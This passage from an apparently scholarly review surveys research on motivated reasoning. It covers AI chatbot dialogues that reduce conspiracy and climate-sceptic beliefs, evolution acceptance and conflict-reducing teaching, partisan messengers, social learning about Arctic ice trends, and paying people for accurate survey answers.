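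Outside a study, sceptics often avoid reading climate science, as Bago, Muller and Bonnefon (2025) note in *Using generative AI to increase sceptics' engagement with climate science*. The researchers used AI to reword headlines so that sceptics would expect to disagree less and feel less bad about reading, without changing the facts. More sceptics then chose to engage with the articles, and those who did moved towards the scientific consensus. This suggests that threat may affect whether people look at the evidence more than how they interpret it.

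### Arguing with an AI about a conspiracy

A text gives every reader the same answer, though readers have different reasons for a belief. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected that this is why corrections of conspiracy theories often fail. A committed believer may know dozens of supposed facts that a general article never mentions.

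The participants were 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each described the theory, gave the evidence for it, and rated their belief from 0 to 100. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI language model, then argued against that evidence over three rounds, which took about eight minutes. A control group talked to the model about something else.

In the first study, belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group, and in the second by 12.3 points. After the conversation in the first study, 27 per cent of the believers leaned towards thinking the theory false, compared with 2 per cent of the control group. The effect did not measurably fade after ten days or two months. Even if everyone who dropped out had gone back to their original belief, the effect would have averaged 12.7 points.

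The conversations also reduced belief in overtly political theories, by 10.6 points for fraud in the 2020 presidential election and by 11.8 points for theories about the COVID-19 pandemic. Trust in AI and in institutions affected how much participants' beliefs changed, as the trust explanation would predict, while their politics had no reliable effect.

The effect was weaker among people who said the theory was extremely important to how they saw the world. They moved by 5.8 points in one analysis, less than half the average in either study, though a second analysis put the typical figure for this group nearer 10. Importance is the study's closest measure of identity, but the two differ, because a theory can be central to someone's view of the world even if none of their friends has heard of it.

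Again, people's belief in the claim under discussion changed more than the general outlook behind it. Their belief in 15 other conspiracy theories fell by about 3 points on average.

### Whether it matters who seems to be speaking

The conversations might have worked because people were talking to a machine, since a chatbot belongs to no party and nobody loses face by conceding to one. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, tested this with 955 people who held either a conspiracy theory or some other belief that experts reject, such as a pseudoscientific claim. All of them talked to an AI model, but the researchers told some that they were talking to an expert. Of the people told this, 45 per cent later described their partner in terms that implied a human, and 21 per cent suspected an AI.

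Neither the label nor a more human style of speech made a detectable difference. Conspiracy beliefs fell by 10 points and the other beliefs by 5. Labels also made no significant difference in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), which used written messages about four policy proposals.

*Artificial Influence?*, by Natasha Goel and her co-authors, seems to contradict this. They told each of 1,690 Americans with false or unsupported beliefs that they were talking to ChatGPT, an expert or another survey respondent, but every conversation was with ChatGPT. Certainty fell in all three groups, and 29 per cent of participants switched to the accurate view. Compared with ChatGPT presented as a fellow respondent, ChatGPT was significantly more persuasive when presented as an expert, but not significantly more persuasive when presented as itself. This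 doesn't establish that the expert label worked better than the ChatGPT label, which was the comparison Boissin and colleagues made, because one effect can be statistically significant and another not even when they are close in size.

A chatbot's apparent neutrality may still matter when people doubt it. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026), ChatGPT tried to correct misconceptions about economics by arguing for the consensus view among economists. It was less persuasive when people perceived it as politically biased. So persuasion appears to depend mostly on the arguments, as long as people have no particular reason to distrust whoever is making them.

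### The same method on climate change

In *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* (2025), her own account of her study, Goel reports that participants became less certain of every Democratic-aligned false belief and most Republican-aligned ones. The exceptions were beliefs about the causes of climate change and the safety of COVID-19 vaccines. She also warns that the study corrected claims of fact, such as whether immigrants commit more crimes than citizens, and did not try to shift attitudes, such as whether there is too much immigration.

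Other teams had more success with climate change, though not as much as Costello and colleagues had with conspiracies. An early study used GPT-3, an older and weaker model. According to the Wisconsin Energy Institute's *Chats with AI shift attitudes on climate change*, the people who had least supported the scientific view were disappointed with the conversation but moved about 6 per cent along the scale towards that view. Their disappointment did not stop them from learning, which counts against the simplest version of the emotional explanation.

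Czarnek and colleagues ran the most informative test in *Addressing climate change skepticism and inaction using human-AI dialogues* (2025). They asked 1,947 people for their main reservation about climate change, then assigned them to discuss it with an AI model, discuss something irrelevant, or read about the scientific consensus. Discussing the reservation with the AI substantially weakened people's confidence in it, while the consensus message did not. Republicans also changed their views, though less than Democrats and independents did.

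General beliefs and attitudes about the climate improved only slightly after either treatment. The conversation did more than the consensus message to make people willing to accept sacrifices and donate to a climate charity. After a month, between 35 and 40 per cent of the conversation's effect remained.

Hornsey and colleagues had weaker results in *The promise and limitations of using GenAI to reduce climate skepticism* (2025). In their first experiment, 949 sceptics talked to ChatGPT and became slightly less confident in their sceptical views and slightly more willing to act. In the second, with 333 people, general scepticism also fell slightly and support for climate policy rose slightly. The effect on scepticism was inconsistent between the two experiments. Doubling the conversation from three rounds to six made no difference, so too little argument does not seem to have been the obstacle.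 *Addressing Climate Action Misperceptions with Generative AI* (2026) contrasts the two studies and notes that the effect Hornsey and colleagues found had gone within two weeks.

It is unclear why conspiracy beliefs stayed down for two months while climate views recovered. Sceptical claims about the climate may be more common in daily life, so people soon hear them again. Or people may need their views on climate change to get along with others, while most believers in a conspiracy don't need theirs for that. Both explanations predict a faster return among people with sceptical friends, so researchers would have to measure both what participants hear from those friends and what they would lose by disagreeing to tell the two apart.

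The reservations people gave Czarnek and colleagues also suggest why policy preferences move so little. The most common was that climate change has natural causes, but only 15 per cent said so. Ten per cent felt overwhelmed by the problem, and 8 per cent worried about what climate policies would do to the economy. A refinery worker who fully accepts the science may still oppose a carbon tax because he could lose his job, and explaining the greenhouse effect again would not give him a reason to change his mind.

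## What evolution teaching changes

The refinery worker objects to a policy, but the pupil's congregation rejects the science itself. If she lacks only knowledge, she should accept evolution once a teacher has explained it properly. If the group or trust explanation is right, she could learn the theory well and still reject it.

### Whether understanding leads to acceptance

*Intentions And Beliefs In Students' Understanding And Acceptance Of Biological Evolution* (Sinatra, Southerland and colleagues, 2003) compared students' views of evolution with their views of photosynthesis, which no church opposes. Students who knew more about photosynthesis were more likely to accept the scientific account of it, but those who knew more about evolution were no more likely to accept evolution. Their understanding of evolution was related instead to habits of thought, such as how open-minded they were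 and how they dealt with ambiguous information.

Evans, Hazel and colleagues, in *Creationism is not the (Only) Problem*, found a similar split among undergraduates. Only students' own creationist beliefs and their parents' attitudes predicted whether the students accepted that species evolved. Creationist beliefs did not predict how well students understood natural selection, but their course grade and their tendency toward goal-directed reasoning did. An example of such reasoning is thinking that giraffes grew long necks because they needed them.

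Deena Weisberg and colleagues, however, found in *No missing link* (2018), a survey of the US population, that people who knew more about evolution were more likely to accept it. They used a more comprehensive test of knowledge than earlier researchers had, according to *Conflation between knowledge and acceptance may contribute to the knowledge gap* (Hodson, Bourne and colleagues, 2026).

Both results can be right. A correlation tends to be weaker when the people in a sample differ less, and students on one course probably differ less in what they know about evolution than adults across a country do. Suppose the correlation between knowledge and acceptance is 0.45 among all adults. Among students whose knowledge varies half as much, the same relationship would produce a correlation of about 0.24, and a study of 60 such students would fail to detect it about half the time.

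The religious mix of a sample also matters. Hodson and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that more knowledge may further raise acceptance where most people already accept evolution, but that facts alone do little where few people accept it.

Researchers also measure knowledge in different ways. Some ask questions with right and wrong answers. Others ask people how far they agree with statements about evolution, and someone who knows that biologists accept a statement may still disagree with it because she thinks it is false. Tests based on agreement therefore partly measure acceptance, so their scores are bound to correlate with it.

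Hodson's team used a test like this with 827 American adults, about half of them agnostics or atheists and the rest nearly all Christians. The non-religious group averaged 24.0 out of 30 on knowledge and the religious group 21.9, and in both groups people who knew more also accepted evolution more. But the 36 Latter-day Saints in the sample evidently knew the theory, since they scored slightly higher on knowledge than the 179 atheists, and they still accepted evolution less (112 points out of 138, compared with 121), though they were a small group.

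Even a real correlation between understanding evolution and accepting it would not show that learning about evolution makes people accept it. *Examining the Interaction of Acceptance and Understanding* (Nadelson and Southerland, 2010) measured students before and after a one-semester course in evolutionary biology. Their acceptance of evolution changed significantly, and so did their understanding of macroevolution, meaning the origin of new species and larger groups. But students who choose such a course may already be willing to believe what it teaches, and their acceptance may have changed because of something the lecturer did other than explain how evolution works.

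People can also accept evolution without understanding much of it. *Acceptance and knowledge of evolutionary theory among third-year university students in Spain* reports that nearly a thousand students of biology, chemistry, history and English averaged 5.4 out of 10 on an evolution exam but 87.2 per cent on a standard measure of acceptance. Religion lowered their acceptance only a little. Like the San Diego park visitors who accepted global warming without being able to explain it, these students presumably took the conclusion on trust.

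The evidence therefore suggests that a lack of knowledge doesn't fully explain religious resistance to evolution. Some people who reject evolution have never understood it, and a good explanation may help them, but others already understand it well enough to pass a test.

### What a survey answer measures

Many figures on Americans' views of evolution come from one true-or-false item. The General Social Survey, which Drummond and Fischhoff used, asks whether "human beings, as we know them today, developed from earlier species of animals". The National Science Board, which oversees the US National Science Foundation, used to treat this as a test of scientific knowledge. The board left the item out of its 2010 report on public attitudes to science because, its officials said, the answers mixed up knowledge and belief (*A fresh look required for S&T indicators survey*, Physics Today, 2010).

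An experiment in the 2012 survey tested that suspicion. Half the respondents judged the plain statement, while the other half judged one that began "according to the theory of evolution", as NCSE's *Evolution in Science and Engineering Indicators 2014* explains. The National Science Board's *Testing Alternative Wording of the Big Bang and Evolution Questions* (2018) concludes that more people answer correctly when the question is about what scientists believe. More people also answer correctly when asked about the evolution of elephants. Someone who says that elephants developed from earlier species but humans did not has grasped the general idea and objects to one application of it.

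According to a summary of Kahan's findings from the Cultural Cognition Project, adding the preface raised correct answers from 55 to 81 per cent. If those figures are right, about a third of the people who know what the theory claims about humans will not affirm the claim themselves. The true share may be smaller, because a person who knows nothing about evolution could guess the right answer from the theory's name in the preface.

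Hodson and colleagues repeated the comparison at a private religious university where almost everyone belonged to the same conservative Christian denomination. They surveyed students in four sections of an introductory biology course before the lessons on evolution. In two sections, 384 students rated their agreement with five statements about evolution. In the other two, 385 students rated the same statements with "according to science" in front of each. The average score was 23.2 out of 30 without the phrase and 24.2 with it, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation.

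That is a real but modest change, equivalent to each student moving one step on one of the five statements. The researchers assigned the wording to whole sections rather than to individual students, so some other difference between the sections could have contributed, although the two groups accepted evolution almost equally. For some students, the gap between knowledge and acceptance was very wide. One who saw the new wording scored 83 per cent on knowledge and 26 per cent on acceptance.

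Kahan draws a stronger conclusion from such results, arguing that the plain item measures people's religious and cultural identity rather than their understanding of science. According to the same summary, he found no correlation between saying one believes in evolution and understanding its basic principles, and disbelief did not stop people from learning them. The sociologist Micah Roos reached a related conclusion in *Measuring science or religion?* (2014). He analysed which answers went together across the whole set of knowledge questions, and found that the items on evolution and the Big Bang reflected a religious outlook more than scientific knowledge.

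But people who reject the statement "humans developed from earlier animals" may mean what they say. They can sincerely think it false and still think it true that "according to the theory of evolution, humans developed from earlier animals," because the two claims are different. Similarly, an atheist would agree that, according to Christianity, Jesus rose from the dead, but would deny that Jesus rose. Nobody would conclude that his denial only shows which group he belongs to.

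The wording experiment supports half of Kahan's claim. It shows that the plain item is a bad test of knowledge, but not that the answers express loyalty instead of belief. A person can sincerely believe something because her group does, which is all that identity-protective cognition requires. Paying people for correct answers does not cleanly separate loyalty from belief either, because a sincere creationist who wants the money will give the answer she expects the researchers to mark as right.

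Some of the apparent rejection of evolution comes from the choice of answers on offer. To avoid forcing people to choose between science and religion, Pew Research Center (2019) tested a question with three options, which let respondents say in one step that humans evolved and that God had a part in it. *Reconciling evolution*, a study of teaching in biology and theology courses, cites Pew's finding that the share of Americans rejecting human evolution fell from 31 to 18 per cent when they could give God a role. These people hadn't learned anything between the two versions. Under the older format, some of them had apparently rejected evolution because accepting it looked like leaving God out.

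### Teaching that lowers the conflict with religion

If some students reject evolution because they think it rules out their faith, showing them that it doesn't have to might persuade them more than explaining natural selection again. The biology education researchers Elizabeth Barnes and Sara Brownell have developed this approach for university courses, and Hodson and colleagues list its recommended practices. Lecturers should acknowledge that students may see a conflict, let them explore their views, explain which kinds of questions science can answer, and describe the range of positions people take. They should also give examples of religious people who accept evolution and point out ways religion and evolution might be compatible.

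The approach rests partly on a survey in which Barnes and other colleagues found that how much conflict students see between evolution and their religion predicts their acceptance of evolution better than how religious they are or how well they understand the theory. But a student who rejects evolution because of Genesis will also report a conflict, so the questionnaire may measure her rejection as well as its cause.

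Early trials provided encouraging but weak evidence. *Reconciling evolution* mentions a six-minute lesson that reduced perceived conflict in 80 per cent of students, but only ten were sampled. Aini, Supriya and colleagues (2024) point out in *Conflict reducing practices in evolution education are associated with increases in evolution acceptance* that few researchers had measured students both before and after teaching, or compared them with students who did not receive it.

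Aini's group, which included Barnes and Brownell, therefore surveyed 6,719 students in 55 introductory biology courses across 14 states, before and after they learned about evolution. The group relied on existing differences between courses rather than telling lecturers how to teach, and asked students about two practices. One was showing examples of religious scientists, leaders and church members who accept evolution. The other was autonomy, meaning that students felt free to decide for themselves whether to accept it.

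Students who reported more autonomy accepted human evolution more by the end of the course, whatever their religion. Acceptance was 0.08 points higher for each unit on the autonomy scale. Examples of religious people who accept evolution made a difference only for highly religious Christians, about 1,100 of the students, whose acceptance was 0.04 points higher for each unit. Both effects are small. The researchers controlled for each student's earlier acceptance and understanding, gender, ethnicity and whether they were majoring in biology.

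They conclude that these practices "led to" greater acceptance, which goes further than their design allows, because they asked students about the teaching after it had finished. A student who had come to accept evolution might remember her lecturer as relaxed about it, while one who had resented the subject all semester might remember the same lecturer as pushy. The researchers checked the students' reports against recordings and course materials from six lecturers, and the two agreed 92 per cent of the time. But that check covered what most students in a class reported, so it can't rule out that classmates' reports differed because of how each felt about evolution.

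Random assignment would deal with this problem. In a November 2024 CV, Barnes (2024) lists a randomized controlled study by largely the same group, then under revision at a journal. Its title refers to evidence that conflict-reducing practices work. Aini and colleagues also call for trials in which lessons differ in only one element, such as the type of role model.

Two of the four explanations fit the survey's finding on religious role models equally well. A Christian biologist shows a devout student that she can accept evolution and still belong, as the group explanation predicts, and the student may be readier to take a fellow Christian's word, as the trust explanation predicts. Neither explains why autonomy was associated with acceptance of evolution among atheists and agnostics, who have no congregation to lose and little reason to distrust biologists. Perhaps students of any belief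 dislike a lecturer who seems to demand agreement, as the emotional explanation would suggest. Aini's group also suggest that autonomy gives students a stronger accuracy goal. Alternatively, students who enjoy a course may both rate the lecturer generously and believe more of what they hear.

### Whether the lecturer must be religious

According to Aini and colleagues, only about a quarter of American biologists have a religious affiliation, while most undergraduates in biology courses do. If the approach worked only for lecturers who share their students' faith, few lecturers could use it.

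Barnes and Brownell (2018), in *Experiences and practices of evolution instructors at Christian universities*, interviewed lecturers and found that almost all used strategies that might reduce the conflict between religion and evolution. The lecturers stressed making the classroom a safe place for religious students to discuss how they felt about evolution. Most wanted their students to accept evolution, but usually did not announce this as a goal. Many had also had to reconcile evolution with their own faith, and drew on that experience. Professors at secular universities, by contrast, often told researchers that they were unwilling to teach in ways that might reduce the conflict.

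The 2024 survey covered the examples that lecturers gave but not the lecturers' own beliefs, so it doesn't settle whether a lecturer's religion matters. A lecturer with no religion can describe a biologist who goes to church, and can also give students autonomy. The results suggest that a match between the example's religion and the student's matters more. In the courses the researchers observed, all the examples of religious biologists were Christian, which may explain why they had no detectable effect on religious students who were not Christian. Another possible explanation is that these students were too few, and their religions too varied, for an effect to show.

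To test whether the lecturer's religion matters, researchers could record the same lesson twice, with the lecturer introducing herself as a Christian in one version and an atheist in the other, and randomly assign students to a version. If the trust explanation is right, devout students should benefit more from the Christian version. If threat is the main problem, a respectful atheist might do just as well, because these students fear contempt for their religion.

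### The objection that this changes the subject

Some biologists think that this kind of teaching raises acceptance by making evolution mean less. According to *Galapagos III World Evolution Summit*, an account of a scientific meeting, Guillermo Paz-y-Miño-C and Avelina Espinosa argue that science and belief in supernatural causes are inherently incompatible. They count theistic evolution, the view that God worked through evolution, as a modern form of creationism. If they are right, a student who moves from Genesis to theistic evolution has only replaced one creationist belief with another, even though her teacher counts the change as a success.

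As evidence that religion and evolution are incompatible, they report that 63 per cent of students openly accepted evolution, compared with 72 per cent of academics who train teachers. But people who spend longer in universities differ in many ways from those who leave, so these figures do not show incompatibility. The fact that some biologists are religious does not prove compatibility either, since people can hold inconsistent beliefs.

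Defenders of the approach reply that evolutionary theory includes no claim about whether God exists or has any influence. Biologists can say that humans and chimpanzees share ancestors and explain how natural selection changed their descendants, but they can't test whether God intended the outcome. The questionnaire that Aini's group used doesn't lower the standard either. It includes the statement that the human species, like others, "is a result of evolution from an ancestral group", and a Christian who agrees with this accepts the same claim as an atheist who agrees.

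The reply works for some religious views better than for others. A student who thinks that God set up the laws of nature and let evolution run can accept any biological explanation. But if she thinks that God stepped in to produce the particular mutations that led to humans, she has replaced natural selection as the explanation for human evolution. Students with either view could agree with the same statements about common ancestry. To tell them apart, lecturers would have to ask how a trait such as upright walking came about, and check whether the answer uses natural selection to explain it.

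Emphasizing autonomy carries a similar risk. A student who hears that accepting evolution is up to her may conclude that the evidence is a matter of taste. A lecturer can avoid this by explaining that she will examine everyone on the evidence, and that students choose only what they go on to believe. The church pupil already has that choice, whatever her teacher says. Acknowledging it doesn't make the teaching less accurate, and it gives her one less thing to resist.

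### Acceptance over time

If people were bound to reject evolution because of their religion, acceptance in the United States should have stayed the same for as long as the country stayed as religious. Acceptance has hardly moved over short periods. The share answering "true" to the General Social Survey's plain statement about evolution was 49 per cent in 2014, 52 per cent in 2016 and 49 per cent in 2018, according to NCSE's *Evolution in Science and Engineering Indicators 2016*, *2018* and *2020*, respectively.

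*Public acceptance of evolution in the United States, 1985–2020*, by Jon Miller, Eugenie Scott and colleagues, combines national surveys from 35 years. Americans were almost evenly split on evolution for about two decades, and then acceptance rose. The researchers linked the rise to more people going to university and taking science courses there, and to a decline in religious fundamentalism.

Acceptance of evolution can rise like this without any fundamentalist changing her mind. Suppose that 30 per cent of a population are fundamentalists, of whom 20 per cent accept evolution, and that 60 per cent of everyone else accepts it. Overall acceptance is then 48 per cent. If the fundamentalist share falls to 20 per cent while opinion within each group stays the same, acceptance rises to 52 per cent. The group has shrunk because members left or their children did not join, but its members are as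 resistant as before. To find out whether fundamentalists changed their minds or the group shrank, researchers would have to follow the same people for years and record both their beliefs and their religion.

Comparing different polls is no substitute, because the wording changes the results so much. Hodson and colleagues cite a Gallup poll in which 40 per cent of Americans said they believed in creation as the Bible describes it. That is more than twice the share who rejected human evolution when Pew offered three options.

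Pew's latest large survey, of 36,908 adults in 2023 and 2024, shows how much opinion varies within a religious group. In that survey, 26 per cent of evangelical Protestants said that humans have always existed in their present form, according to Branch's report for NCSE, *Vast majority of Americans accept human evolution, new survey finds*. Pew warns that the question cannot be compared directly with the one it asked in 2014, so this is not evidence of a trend. But it means that most evangelicals do not choose the answer outsiders tend to expect. The pupil's congregation may make rejecting evolution a condition of belonging, but evangelical Christianity as a whole does not seem to. If she moved to a different church, she might be able to keep her religion and change her mind about fossils.

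## Whether changing the source, the audience or the stakes changes judgments

If the pupil moved to a different church, she would hear about fossils from different people, different people would hear her opinion, and she would lose less by accepting evolution. Researchers have tried to change these factors one at a time, mostly with political groups rather than religious ones. They have also tried to make corrections less threatening, and have studied judges and lawyers, who are trained to set their own opinions aside.

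### A messenger from one's own side

Both the trust explanation and the group explanation predict that a correction will work better when it comes from a member of the listener's own group, as with the religious role models in biology courses.

The political scientists Salil Benegal and Lyle Scruggs tested whether the source of a correction changes people's judgments about climate change, and described the results in The Monkey Cage (2018), a political science blog. They ran a pilot with 970 people and a main experiment with 1,338. Everyone read an article in which a Republican politician denied the scientific consensus. Some versions ended there, and the rest added a correction from climate scientists, Democratic politicians or Republican politicians.

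Republicans and independents changed their views on climate change most when the correction came from Republicans. The difference was largest for how serious they thought the problem was, where corrections from Republicans worked up to 15 per cent better than those from scientists. Democrats also agreed with the science more after a correction from a Republican than after one from a Democrat. Benegal told Michigan Public (2018) that scientists' corrections generally worked on Republicans and independents too, but less well.

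The group explanation does not easily account for the independents and Democrats, who had no standing among Republicans to protect. UConn Today's *Republicans More Persuasive than Scientists on Climate Change* reports the researchers' explanation that a Republican who accepts climate science surprises people and may suffer politically for it. To see why that matters, suppose Tom, who distrusts scientists, thinks a Republican senator would defend climate science 20 per cent of the time if it were true and 5 per cent of the time if it were false. The likelihood ratio is then 4, and his belief rises from 40 to 73 per cent. The scientist's statement had raised it by one percentage point, because he expected that statement either way.

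The experiment gives only rough estimates for Republicans, the people who matter most here. They made up about a fifth of the main sample, so each of the four groups had fewer than 70 of them on average.

Later tests have been less encouraging. *The limited effects of partisan and consensus messaging in correcting science misperceptions* (2021) covered the threats from COVID-19 and climate change and the efficacy of vaccines. It compared corrections that cited a scientific consensus with standard corrections, which did not. A consensus correction endorsed by the reader's own party worked no better than a standard one, and readers found a correction endorsed by the other party less credible. Benegal and Scruggs had no comparable condition with an unattributed correction.

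Carpenter and Cruz (2026), in *Oneness With the Source as a Means of Reducing Motivated Reasoning*, tried to persuade Americans to support a tax on meat, which would reduce emissions from livestock. In their first study, 651 people read the same message from a conservative, liberal or bipartisan organisation. Whether the organisation shared the reader's politics made no reliable difference to whether the reader intended to argue for the tax. In the second study, with 855 people, the message came from a conservative radio host, a liberal professor or the head of an agricultural company. The professor persuaded Democrats more than Republicans, but the radio host was not especially persuasive to Republicans.

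The researchers also asked readers how far they would use the word "we" for themselves and the source. Republicans felt no closer to the radio host than Democrats did. A conservative who proposes taxing meat may stop seeming like a conservative, and so lose the shared identity that was supposed to make him persuasive. The study was about support for a policy, which readers could reject without getting any fact wrong.

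A source's party does seem to affect how much people trust it. *Partisanship overcomes framing in shaping solar geoengineering perceptions* (Magistro, Debnath and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,123 American voters that varied who provided information about reflecting sunlight to cool the planet and how they presented it. Whether the source shared the voter's party mattered much more than the presentation, both for trust in the source and for support for the technology. In the study of economic misconceptions described earlier, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) also found that warning people that ChatGPT was biased against their party cut its persuasive effect by 28 per cent.

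Some of this trust in the politically like-minded is misplaced. In *Epistemic spillovers* (Marks, Copland and colleagues, 2019), participants learned about other people's political views and how well those people sorted shapes. Participants thought those who shared their politics were better at sorting shapes, and turned to them for help even when others were more accurate. Political views don't indicate who sorts shapes well, and participants had better evidence in each person's results, so a Bayesian couldn't defend this trust the way they could defend trusting a fellow conservative about taxes.

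### Learning from a mixed group

In 2013 the US National Snow and Ice Data Center reported the sixth smallest extent of Arctic sea ice on record. The 2012 extent was the smallest, so the last point on the graph was higher than the one before it. Akpan (2018), in *How seeing a political logo can impair your understanding of facts*, recalls that some news outlets reported a 60 per cent increase in ice, although the thirty-year trend was steeply downward.

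Guilbeault, Becker and Centola (2018), in *Social learning and partisan bias in the interpretation of climate trends*, used NASA's version of this graph to test whether conservatives and liberals could learn from each other. They asked 2,400 people to forecast the amount of ice in 2025. Each person answered alone, then had two chances to revise. Some revised alone. Others belonged to a network of 20 conservatives and 20 liberals, and before each revision saw the average answer of the four people they were linked to. In one kind of network, they saw only this average. In the second, they also saw the logos of the two parties at the bottom of the screen, but not anyone's own politics. In the third, they also saw the political ideology of the four people they were linked to.

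The group explanation predicts that people will learn less once something reminds them of their party. The trust explanation also predicts less learning in the networks that revealed ideology, because people can discount answers from the other side. It gives less reason to expect this effect from the logos, which don't show who gave which answer.

At first, about 40 per cent of conservatives and 26 per cent of liberals wrongly forecast an increase in ice. *Can Social Media Networks Reduce Political Polarization on Climate Change?*, a university news release by Sloane, reports that in the networks without party cues, 88 per cent of Republicans and 86 per cent of Democrats (its names for the two groups) eventually forecast a decline. People who just had time to think again improved by only a few points. When the screen showed the party logos, Damon Centola told Sloane, "all the social learning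 effects disappeared."

That claim is too strong. The supplement to *Social Learning and Partisan Bias in the Interpretation of Climate Trends* also reports how far people's forecasts were from NASA's projection of 4.04 million square kilometres. The table shows how much the average error fell between the first answer and the last, in millions of square kilometres.

| Condition | Conservatives | Liberals |
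|---|---|---|
| No contact with others | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| Mixed network, no party cues | 0.57 | 0.26 |
| Mixed network, party logos | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| Mixed network, ideology shown | 0.57 | 0.58 |

On this measure, conservatives improved as much with party cues as without them. Liberals improved more with cues, though one unusual network pulled down their figure for the condition without cues. The two measures can give different results because a person can get closer to the truth without changing the direction of the forecast. Someone who lowers a forecast from 7 million to 6.4 million still expects more ice than there was in 2013. Party cues may therefore have stopped some conservatives from adopting the other side's answer without stopping them from moving towards it.

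A further test in the supplement held the peer information constant. Nearly 700 people saw preselected answers from four supposed participants. Two answers were too high, and two were lower and in the right direction. When the answers had no labels, significantly more conservatives corrected their forecast than spoiled it. When the high answers were labeled as coming from conservatives and the low ones from liberals, that difference was no longer reliable. This is better evidence that labels matter, but it doesn't show why. A conservative may prefer answers from his own side because he trusts them or because he wants to fit in.

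The researchers also set up five networks of conservatives only. In these, the share forecasting a decline rose from about 59 per cent to 71 per cent, compared with a final share of 88 per cent in the mixed networks without cues. The conservative-only groups may have learned something too, but five networks are too few to establish it.

*The wisdom of partisan crowds* (Becker, Porter and Centola, 2019) found clearer learning within single-party groups. Separate groups of Republicans and Democrats answered questions on matters such as how unemployment had changed under President Obama. After people saw answers from others in their group, their beliefs became 35 per cent more accurate, according to George Washington University's *Echo Chambers May Not Be as Dangerous as You Think* (2019). The two parties' answers also moved closer together, even though neither party had seen the other's.

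A group's average answer can improve without any outside opinion if members with better answers hold on to them more firmly. Suppose the correct figure is 10, one member guesses 12 and another guesses 30. If the first stays put and the second moves halfway, to 21, their average falls from 21 to 16.5. If the member with the worse answer is the one who holds firm, the average moves further from the correct figure.

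Social influence does not always benefit groups. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and found that the effect depends on how people's first guesses are spread out and on whether a few members have most of the influence. The effect also depends on what people tell one another. In *Probabilistic social learning improves the public’s judgments of news veracity*, people of every political leaning improved their judgments more when they shared how likely they thought a news story was to be true, which let them express uncertainty, than when they shared only a yes or no.

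The people in all these groups were strangers, and the researchers had encouraged them to be accurate. The forecasters of Arctic ice, for example, knew that better answers would earn them more money. Members of a congregation discussing fossils have other aims, and they know who said what.

### Paying for correct answers

The group explanation predicts that people will agree with their party less if disagreeing earns them money. But a person can change her answer for money without changing her mind, because her original answer may not have been sincere. Survey researchers use the term "partisan cheerleading" when people give answers they don't believe to support their party. For example, a Republican who knows that unemployment fell under a Democratic president may say it rose, because he enjoys criticising the president and faces no penalty for a wrong answer.

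In 2015 the political scientist John Bullock and his colleagues tested how much of the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers to factual questions about politics comes from partisan cheerleading. In their first experiment, they offered some of the participants a chance to win a gift card for correct answers, which reduced the gap by about 55 per cent.

In the second experiment, paying for correct answers reduced the partisan gap by about 60 per cent, and by about 80 per cent when the researchers also paid a smaller amount for "don't know". Paying for "don't know" separates people who hold a belief from people who are guessing. If a correct answer earns a dollar and "don't know" earns 30 cents, someone who is only 20 per cent sure of an answer will earn more on average by choosing "don't know". The results therefore show that many people who gave their party's answer had no firm belief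 to defend.

Markus Prior, Gaurav Sood and Kabir Khanna reached a similar result in the same year with questions about the economy. Both payment and a written request to be accurate considerably reduced partisan bias. The researchers concluded that surveys often show what people like to say about the economy rather than what they know. Khanna and Sood later paid people to interpret tables like the one Kahan used for gun bans. Some people had been giving the wrong answer because they preferred it, even though they understood the table, so at least part of the apparent bias in reading such tables was in what people reported.

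*Do you really believe that?* reports a similar split on climate change. When researchers asked Republicans for their attitude, about 15 per cent vehemently rejected the claim that temperatures had risen over the past century. No such group stood out when the researchers paid the same people for accurate estimates. On race and crime, about 30 per cent of Democrats formed an extreme group in the attitude question, but no such group appeared in the paid estimates. But an attitude scale invites strong statements in a way that a request for a figure does not, so the money may explain only part of the difference.

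Payment can also make people think more carefully. Steve Rathje and colleagues (2023) ran four experiments in which 3,364 Americans judged whether political headlines were true. Small payments for correct judgments made people more accurate and reduced partisan bias by about 30 per cent, mainly because people became more willing to accept true headlines that suited the other party. Accuracy fell when the researchers instead asked people to pick out headlines that their own side would like. This supports the group explanation, since thinking about their allies was enough to make people judge facts less accurately.

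Payment can therefore change an answer in at least three ways. It can make people admit what they already know, give them a reason to think harder, or lead them to guess what the person paying wants to hear. Few of these studies asked people for their views again after the payments ended. Payment also doesn't remove every difference. The people forecasting Arctic ice were already being paid for accuracy when they gave their first answers, and conservatives were still 14 percentage points less likely than liberals to read the trend correctly. Payment can't give people knowledge they lack, and someone who sincerely thinks the ice is growing will bet that it is.

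### Having to explain oneself

People also have a stake in a judgment when they will have to justify it to someone. In a 1999 review of research on this kind of accountability, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock found that it makes people more careful only under fairly narrow conditions, and that its effect depends heavily on who is asking for the justification.

If people know what their audience thinks, they tend to move towards its view, which saves them the effort of working out an answer. The plumber does this when he tells his neighbours that scientists exaggerate. If people have already committed themselves to a view, they look for reasons why they were right. But if they learn before forming an opinion that they will have to explain it to someone whose views they don't know, they consider objections in advance, because they can't simply agree with that person. They are most likely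 to do this when the audience is well informed, cares about accuracy and how people reach their judgments, and has a legitimate reason to ask.

In an earlier experiment by Tetlock, participants read evidence from a murder case in different orders. Normally, the evidence they saw first had too much influence on their verdict. Telling participants that they would have to justify their verdict prevented this bias, but only if they were told before they read the evidence.

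Accountability gives people an accuracy goal, but they still need to know which information matters. In another study by Tetlock, accountable participants gave more weight to irrelevant details about a person, apparently because they were trying to use all the information they had. The pupil might think longer about fossils if she had to explain her view to a stranger, but she would still be relying on the arguments she knew.

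Most of this research used questions where participants had no group to please. It supports the general claim that people adjust their judgments to an audience, but it doesn't show that an unknown audience can weaken a belief that a known audience has rewarded for years.

### Reducing the threat

If the emotional explanation is right, self-affirmation exercises should help people accept unwelcome evidence by making them feel secure. A participant chooses a value that matters to her, such as friendship or creativity, and writes a few sentences about a time when it was important. The exercise doesn't involve the disputed issue, but it reminds her that she has other reasons to think well of herself, so being wrong about the issue matters less.

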